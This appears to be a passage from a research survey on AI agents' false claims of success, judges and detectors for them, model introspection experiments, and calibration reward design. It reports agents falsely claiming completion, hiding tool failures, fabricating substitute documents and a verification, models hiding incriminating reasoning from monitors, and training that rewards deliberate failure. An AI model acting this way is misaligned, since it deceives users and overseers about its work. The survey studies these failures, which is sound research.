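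Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind and it produced just 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ in that they involve troubleshooting a device, and agents failed at 11% of them, compared with 22% in each of the other domains.

The labelling could explain part of the gap, because several of the word patterns concern refunds, bookings and orders, which rarely come up when someone is fixing a phone. But even if every ambiguous telecom message were a false success, telecom's share would be only 21%, less than half the share in airline or retail. Running the same tasks with and without the customer's view of the result would show whether that view matters.

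### False success in personal apps

Advani's second dataset does not rely on word patterns. It comes from AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so its claim is unambiguous. Agents reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a status.

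This figure is not directly comparable with the customer-service results. The models were older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder). Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. From the other two designs, Advani left out the 1,042 runs that stopped without writing a status. Counting those runs as failures without a false claim would lower the share to about 49%, close to the figures for airline and retail.

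In many of the false successes, the agent read data from an app several times, then declared the task complete without trying to change anything. If the task required a change, the agent could have seen from its own list of commands that it had never tried to make it. This looks more like a failure to recognise evidence than a lack of it. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34), so giving up early cannot explain all of the false claims.

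### Judges and simple detectors

Companies often monitor agents with a judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The prompts included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run step by step. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64.

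Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Three of the judges did rate confidently worded runs as much less likely to have failed than runs with an admission. But removing the last message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64, which suggests that the wording wasn't the main problem. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, didn't help. Many of these failures may be hard to see in the record, in which case the agents may not have recognised them.

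Advani's much simpler detectors did better. They count words and word pairs, give more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks not in the training data, their AUROC was about 0.83 to 0.85. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that one detector scored as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms.

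The detectors' results could be circular, because the labels and the detectors' main clues both came from the wording of the last message. Advani therefore trained a detector on everything except that message, and its score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92 on a random sample of runs. The clues are real but specific to a setting. Detectors trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest detector scored 0.83. None of the detectors checks whether the refund exists, so Advani recommends using them to choose which runs to inspect and suggests checking the database directly when the stakes are high.

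The paper also reports that judges did poorly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this is weak evidence of whether they notice failures. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and the agents claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A perfect judge asked whether each agent had completed its task would answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The simple detectors scored up to 0.95 at telling the claims of success from the admissions of failure, which anyone could do by reading the status that the agent wrote.

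### Robots that stop too soon

The best evidence that agents can see a failure and not recognise it comes from robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on controlling simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi, setting a table and lining up dominoes so that they would topple onto a bell. Reaching the goal didn't end a run, so the agent had to decide when it was finished. A separate program scored the result, and the agent didn't see the score.

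| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims made without another look* | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| False claims that a fresh judge spotted* | 70.2% | 80.9% |

*\*On 23 tasks whose outcome is visible in the final images.*

Agents that didn't ask for another look usually had recent pictures of the result anyway, because the harness automatically returned new images from every camera after each reply that moved an arm. The fourth row is therefore weaker evidence that the agents did not look than it may seem.

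Bai and colleagues then tested whether those pictures were enough to judge success. They gave a fresh run of GPT-6 Astra the task with its hint and the last images the agent had received, and asked whether the task had succeeded. This judge spotted most of the false claims. It also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's, so it didn't catch the false claims simply by being strict.

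The model that made the false claims in Codex could usually see the failure when it looked at the images afresh. The evidence is weaker for Claude Code, because the judge was a different model and may be better at interpreting such scenes. The researchers also left out one task that neither agent solved and six whose results are hard to see in a still image, such as playing a tune. The percentages therefore apply only to tasks where a picture can show whether the agent succeeded. A fresh look helps less when the failure is harder to see, as with finished code, which Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers judged barely better than chance.

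In one domino run, Codex reported that it had placed four dominoes in a chain and that "one blue domino fell during handling", but still declared the task complete. The fresh judge said the fallen domino broke the chain, so the bell would never ring. Codex probably wasn't trying to hide the failure, since it disclosed the fall, but it didn't recognize that the fall meant the task had failed.

Some false claims came from agents not checking their work. On a real robot arm, Claude Code wrote a short program that placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and then wrongly reported success. In successful runs, agents often placed an object, inspected it and corrected its position.

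Bai and colleagues gave the agent automatic checks on each grasp and placement. When the harness reported failed actions, the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed to have finished the task fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Each version had only 16 failed runs, so the difference is a single claim. When the harness also retried failed actions, the share fell to 75%, but more runs failed, and there were 15 false claims, compared with 14 without the checks. Checks on individual actions can also miss failures, because an agent can carry out every grasp correctly and still put the pieces in the wrong arrangement.

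The share of failures that an agent reports as successes can also rise while the number of false reports falls. When Claude Code sent one action at a time with three of the interfaces, it failed in 38 of 90 runs and falsely claimed success in 27 of them (71%). When it wrote programs that combined several actions, it failed in 22 runs and falsely claimed success in 19 of them (86%).

### Agents that do not mention a failure

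In other experiments, the agents received plain evidence that something had gone wrong. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a tool that couldn't open the file in question. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old. The researchers borrow the term "upward deception" from studies of employees who hide bad news from their managers. They define it as

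Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the full record of the run. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition holds when the task looks successful in the report but was a failure according to the record. Nothing in the formula refers to what the agent recognised or intended, so it covers all three explanations of the missing refund despite the name.

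| Obstacle | What counted as misleading | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one will | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% |
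| The document does not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

Some agents went further and created a substitute for the missing file. They did this in 22.3% of cases where they had no download tool and 45.0% of cases where the document didn't exist. Rates varied a great deal by situation, even for a single model. GPT-5 failed to mention the broken reading tool 62.5% of the time, but it always reported that a document was missing.

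The agents facing a broken tool received an error message, so lack of evidence cannot explain why they didn't report the failure. Presenting the study at a 2026 conference, Guo and colleagues say that the record often shows an agent recognising the obstacle and then deciding to guess or invent a substitute. In their example, an agent notes that it can't find a document online, decides to write it itself, and tells the user that it has finished. Such cases support the explanation that the agent recognised the failure and reported success anyway, although the researchers don't count how many runs were like this.

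Even so, some failures went unreported because of how the tasks were set. Some tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to mention a problem. Removing the format requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Explicitly instructing the same DeepSeek model to be honest also lowered its rate, from 63.8% to 25.0%.

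The researchers also gave one agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. When the reading tool was broken, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. When the file opened normally but didn't contain the answer, they fell only from 90.0% to 67.5%. A plausible reason is that an error message is easy to recognise, so the agent needed only a way to report it, while recognising that a file is irrelevant takes judgement. Similar rates of unreported failure can therefore have different causes in different tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents tend not to report failures because training and benchmarks often reward answers that look complete more than they reward reporting a problem.

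### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe how a new model was tested, including some tests of honest reporting. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a test of how the model summarises flawed work. The researchers gave it the record of a coding session that had not fully succeeded, for instance because the code failed some tests or the agent had left out a requested feature. They then asked for a summary without asking whether anything was wrong, and in some versions they also praised the work.

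Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of its summaries, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. The card calls this a fivefold reduction, but the figures differ by a factor of about 7.5. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's card by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the newer Fable 5, released in June, had a rate of 4.6% on a similar test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

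These rates apply only to sessions with something to disclose. If one session in five ended with such a problem, a rate of 3.7% would mean about seven misleading summaries per thousand sessions. The evidence was always in the record, so a failure to gather it can't explain the misleading summaries. The test can't show whether a model overlooked the problem or recognised it and left it out. Anthropic also points out that the model being tested had not done the work itself, and that the records were shorter than many real sessions in which the problem occurs.

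Two other tests in the same card come closer to separating the explanations. In one, models had to work out a setting's value by tracing it through several files of a small program that the researchers had designed to mislead. Opus 4.7 answered wrongly 25% of the time, mostly because it relied on a reasonable guess instead of checking. In the other test, the data contained broken measurements that the existing code handled badly, for example by counting them as zero. Models that failed usually noticed the problem but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 got a perfect score on both tests, although Anthropic describes them as relatively simple.

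OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, the model found that the script had been given the known answer and that the calculation had never produced it.

This looks like knowing misreporting, but the published summary isn't enough to establish that. The card says that the model "knew" it had not done the work, but this comes from a summary by OpenAI's automated monitor, which is itself a language model. The model's discovery after the challenge could also mean that it had never looked closely at how the script got its result.

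OpenAI also estimated how often such reports occur in ordinary use. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. It forecast that the new model would produce about 30% fewer replies that misrepresent finished work than GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only chat, where the model usually has less to report than in a long coding session. OpenAI still saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results in its internal coding work, though it describes the overall rate of misaligned behaviour there as low.

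OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so the drop doesn't show how much more accurate the new model's work reports are.

### When the reasoning doesn't match the report

A model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it recognised a failure, but it can be misleading about what the final report will contain. OpenAI examined runs with broken tools or impossible coding tasks where a monitor reading only the reasoning had failed to predict a misleading reply. GPT-5.6 Sol typically recognised in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable. It often treated this as a temporary problem, and in some cases it planned to be open about it. Its final reply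 could still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 had more often stated outright that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

The two models' false replies could look identical to a user, but their reasoning differs. GPT-5.5's reasoning contains something like a plan to give a false account. In these GPT-5.6 Sol cases, the model recognised the evidence, but its reasoning contains no such plan. It may have lost track of the problem while writing the reply or followed a learned habit of writing confident summaries. The reasoning may also have left something out.

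This kind of evidence is becoming harder to get. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. For models like this, reasoning that shows no sign of deception is weaker evidence that a false report was an honest mistake. Researchers will have to rely more on experiments that change what the agent can see, or what it expects others to check, and measure how its reports change.

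## Whether self-assessment uses information that only the model has

When a model estimates its own chances of success, it can use evidence that anyone could see in its record, such as an error message, but it might also use information that no reader can see. As a language model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and only part of the information in them reaches its output. If a model gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug, that estimate could depend on activations that vary with how well it has understood the bug. It could also come from general knowledge that another model could use just as well, such as how often models fix bugs of this kind.

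The answer affects which model an operator should use to assess reliability. If self-assessment uses general knowledge, a different model would do just as well, and a stronger one may do better. If it uses internal information, the model that did the work can provide something that an outside reviewer couldn't get from its text.

### Testing for privileged access

A system has privileged access to information about itself when it can use that information and an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. People have privileged access to their own hunger, for example, which others have to infer from outward signs. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a language model to have privileged access to a fact about itself: someone who sees only the text going in and out can't reliably recover the fact, and the model can, because its internal states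 encode it.

In the standard test, researchers train two models on a record of how the first one behaved, then ask both to predict what the first will do in new cases. If the first model predicts its own behavior better than the second does, the record alone can't explain the difference.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on models that are now old. The researchers asked each model about a property of an answer it would give, such as the second character of its continuation of a sentence. They trained each model on 30,000 examples and required it to answer without step-by-step reasoning. The final test used kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

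| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

*Share of predictions that were right.*

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. GPT-4o received no new training in predicting itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

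The models may predict their own behavior through self-simulation, working out an answer internally and then extracting the property in question. That would also explain where they failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common result when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. An agent's task is much longer than a film review, and its course depends on tool outputs that don't exist yet. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when they predicted whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

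### A model resembles itself

A model could predict itself well without using information about its internal state. Suppose two models favour different words, and each guesses a word it favours when asked how either model will continue a text. Each will be right about itself more often than about the other. A fairer test would compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a nearly identical model predicts it.

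In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one by the probability it gave to each, and again by asking it which was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage after controlling for how similar the models were, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

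This shows that beating a dissimilar model is weak evidence of privileged access, though it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict their own behaviour. The same problem affects *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, because the other models all came from different families. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict their own behaviour and the other's, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it.

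The effort required also matters, because a researcher with full access to a model can, with enough work, read any of its activations. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same effort or less. By this standard, a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer hasn't introspected, since anyone else could read it just as easily.

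In one study, researchers tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Temperature may be an especially hard case, though, because the program applies it after the network has finished its calculation.

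### Predicting correct answers

Predicting a model's output is easier in one respect than predicting whether that output is right, because correctness also depends on the world. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own forecasts. Later work extended the comparison to larger models and more kinds of questions.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's success on a general knowledge test. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true of Llama's.

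Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined activations directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For each target model, they compared a probe trained on its own activations with probes trained on other models' activations for the same questions.

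Across all questions, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected another model's success usually predicted the target's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

On factual questions, the target's own activations then had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They still had none on mathematical questions. This difference makes sense if the private information is about memory, because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem.

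The advantage is too small to be very useful in practice. The published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had an average AUROC across layers of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage, because the other model succeeds on these questions only when the target fails. Any signal that the other model will succeed would therefore wrongly suggest that the target will too. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved code or agents.

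### Inserting a concept into a model

Another approach is to change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. The method, concept injection, has three steps:

1. Record the activations when the model reads a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The remaining pattern represents the concept.
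2. Add this pattern to the activations while the model answers an unrelated prompt.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is correct.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state did.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and the model doesn't work it out by reading its own earlier text.
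- Metacognitive representation: the network registers a fact about its state before describing it.

The fourth criterion excludes a simple kind of false positive. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that word has become more likely. Answering whether a thought has been injected requires a further step. Lindsey treats success on this question as only indirect evidence that a model meets that criterion.

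Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and place in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

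Failures were usually plain denials. With "ocean" injected, one answer denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

An experiment by Lindsey is also relevant to agents' reports of their own actions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier internal state. After the Gemini CLI incident, a Hacker News commenter suggested a similar but less controlled test, in which a model would have to explain a fake record of its actions.

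### What models detect after an injection

A model can detect an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected the injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, depending on where they made the injection, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

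The timing of the guesses also suggests two separate processes. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones could take more than 40. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, the model detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names therefore seem to come largely from the injection continuing to push the model towards a word as it answers, not from the detection.

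Some of the detections may not be genuine. At many points in the network, an injection made Qwen as likely to agree that another model had received an injected thought as to agree that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where its answers about itself differed more from its other answers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models can detect a disturbance, because at settings like this one the models reported injected thoughts more often than they agreed with any of the false claims.

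Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers added the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because outsiders have no access to their activations.

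An odd prompt also puts the network in an unusual state, so these models could have been responding to their internal state in both conditions. But the result undermines the claim that they specifically detect interference with their activations. Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect detector needn't represent its own states, because a simple rule that flagged overly large activations would give the same answers.

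That objection matters more for theories of introspection than for self-assessment. An operator could use even a crude internal alarm if it went off more often before failures than before successes. The injection experiments don't test whether one does, because an injected concept isn't a mistake in the model's work.

Singh and colleagues also found that labels computed from a model's activations can be predictable from the input alone. This finding matters more directly for self-assessment, because earlier studies had treated a model's success at predicting such labels about itself as a sign of introspection. In one such study, the label reflected how strongly a model held to a fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that received only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one version of this label correctly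 57% of the time for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 48% for the model itself.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether a model could control its internal states when the visible text gave no clue to what was being scored. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, which the researchers computed from its activations without telling the model what it measured. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets. A model might still be able to detect a state that it can't control.

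### Comparing the report with the decision

If a model's report about a decision comes from the process that produced the decision, reporting and deciding should use some of the same parts of the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this overlap in models trained to choose on behalf of fictional characters. Each character, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines, gave random weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. During training, the model saw which option each character preferred but never the weights. In a separate session, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

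A Qwen3-32B model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report.

The researchers then built 32 models on the early version and 32 on the later one. They measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the behaviour.

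This is better evidence of introspection than accurate reports alone, but its scope is narrow. The accurate reporters all came from the later version and the inaccurate ones all came from the early version, so the experiment mainly compares two stages of one model's training. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't classify an individual model with confidence. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are right for reasons unrelated to how it decides. Their experiment concerned preferences, but researchers could in principle ask the same question about an agent's forecast of success and the work it describes.

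### The delegate game

Researchers can also look for an internal sense of confidence without asking the model to report it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the delegate game, a model is given a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes earlier questions and the teammate's results, so the model can judge how good the teammate is.

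Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model got right on its own. A model with a useful sense of its confidence should keep those questions and pass on the rest. It might instead rely on visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length or topic, so Ackerman controlled for these statistically. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

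Many of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025, did better than chance. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 between answering a question in the game and having got it right before. For example, a model that would get half the questions right and passes on half of them would reach 0.3 by passing on 65% of the questions it would get wrong and 35% of those it would get right. More recent models generally did better.

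The team's score measures this ability less reliably. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on difficult science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. Some models delegated too much or too little, which lowered their scores even if they could tell the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. Conversely, in Barkan and colleagues' test with coding contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by declining more work, without getting better at telling good contracts from bad.

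The game doesn't show that the model uses information only it has. Ackerman controlled only for signs of difficulty that had been measured, and a second model with the same evidence might have predicted the delegating model's mistakes equally well.

### Signals that stated confidence leaves out

Operators can sometimes get information from a model that its stated confidence doesn't include. The easiest to get is the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, for example, it might assign 0.6 to "B" and 0.3 to "C". The model can't read these numbers while it is answering, but an earlier part of its calculation may contain similar information.

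In Ackerman's tests, the probability of the chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. The models' decisions to delegate correlated more strongly with the spread of probability across the options (nearly 0.5 for the best model) than with correctness. This suggests that the models used an internal signal of uncertainty that only imperfectly indicated whether they were right. Models that reasoned before answering usually gave nearly all the probability to one option, so their final probabilities contained little information. Further training can change how well such probabilities predict success.

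Token probabilities are harder to use for agents. A model may give `mkdir` a probability near 1 as the next word of its command and still get the path wrong. When researchers rescaled the probabilities that models gave to pieces of their code, the rescaled probabilities predicted success little better than the base rate did.

Probes can detect information that never reaches the output. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models often denied an injection that had left a trace in their middle layers. There, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this difference. Similarly, the activations of a model that always states 100% confidence might still differ between its successes and its failures.

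To build a probe, however, an operator needs access to the activations and a set of past attempts with known outcomes. The probe may also partly measure how familiar the subject is, and not only whether the model knows the answer. Ashuach and colleagues found signs of this when they reduced the questions to their names and nouns and the probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions.

### Accuracy without introspection

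A model can assess itself accurately without access to its internal state. If the harness supplies a log showing that 930 of 1,000 similar file writes took effect, the model, like any other reader of the log, can estimate a 93% chance that the next one will. On Ashuach and colleagues' mathematical questions, an outside model's activations were as informative as those of the model being assessed. The model's lack of privileged access does not matter to the operator when an outsider's forecast is equally good.

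Genuine introspection can also lead to a wrong answer. A model that has learned a false date may recall it easily and correctly report that the recall was strong. Ashuach and colleagues cite research by Chi and colleagues in which models' internal states looked the same whether the models recalled false information or gave correct answers. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model seems to have used its earlier activations, which led it to report that it had chosen a word when it hadn't.

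For an agent, much of the relevant information is outside the model. The model's activations might show that it was unsure which command to choose, but they are the same whether or not other software later alters that command. Yang and colleagues, for example, found Windows tools changing backslashes on the way to the target program. Even perfect introspection at the moment of sending could not have shown the model whether a call would arrive intact.

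## Training a model to predict its own success

Even without introspection, a model can learn which of its attempts tend to fail if its training compares its predictions with the results. Most training for reasoning rewards only success, not accurate predictions of it.

### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model answers many questions, a program checks each answer and assigns a reward, and the training adjusts the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours guessing. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a correct guess earns 1 whether the model states 20% confidence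 or 100%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the trained model gave almost every answer 90% to 100% confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Its calibration error still fell, from 0.53 to 0.37, because more of its confident answers were right. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

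Confidence can also rise during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%. They explain that a model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on one right answer, and that this certainty carries over to similar questions that the model gets wrong. Their proof overstates the pressure toward a single answer, though, because a model that spread its probability over several right answers would earn the same reward.

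### Proper scoring rules

To give a model a reason to state doubt, the reward has to depend on its stated confidence. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. As a reward, it is

R = −(q − Y)²

where q is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let p be the true probability of success, meaning the share of successes among cases that the model can't tell apart. The average reward is then

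E[R] = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= −(q² − 2pq + p)
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The model's choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. Its average reward is therefore highest when it states its true chance of success. With a 70% chance of success, a model averages −0.21 by stating 70%, −0.25 by stating 90% and −0.30 by stating 100%.

Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty is the unsquared gap between q and Y, the same model scores −0.42 on average when it states 70% and −0.30 when it states 100%, so training would push it towards false certainty. The logarithmic score, which is ln(q) after a success and ln(1 − q) after a failure, is proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

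### Rewarding success as well as honesty

A model trained only on the Brier reward can also raise its score by making sure it fails. At honest confidence, where q = p, the average reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when either success or failure is certain. A model with a 60% chance of success averages −0.24. It may not be able to raise that chance to 100%, but it can always lower it to zero by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

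Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding the ordinary reward for correctness:

R = Y − (q − Y)²

The average reward becomes

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (q − p)²

If a model's stated confidence matches its actual chance of success, p, its average reward is p². Improving that chance from 60% to 70% raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.49, and failing deliberately earns no reward. But the incentive to improve is weak on very hard tasks, where going from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under the usual reward.

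The reward for correctness and the penalty for squared error must also be balanced. If the squared error counts k times as much as correctness, a model that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns an average reward of p − kp(1 − p). This rises with p across the whole range only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, a model with a 40% chance of success averages −0.08 if it tries and 0 if it fails on purpose and reports zero confidence. If the logarithmic score is added to correctness instead, the model earns a higher average reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

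Training does find these shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued with the Brier reward alone, it began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score was a perfect zero, and so was its accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared many rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, including these:

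| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of right answers on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.*

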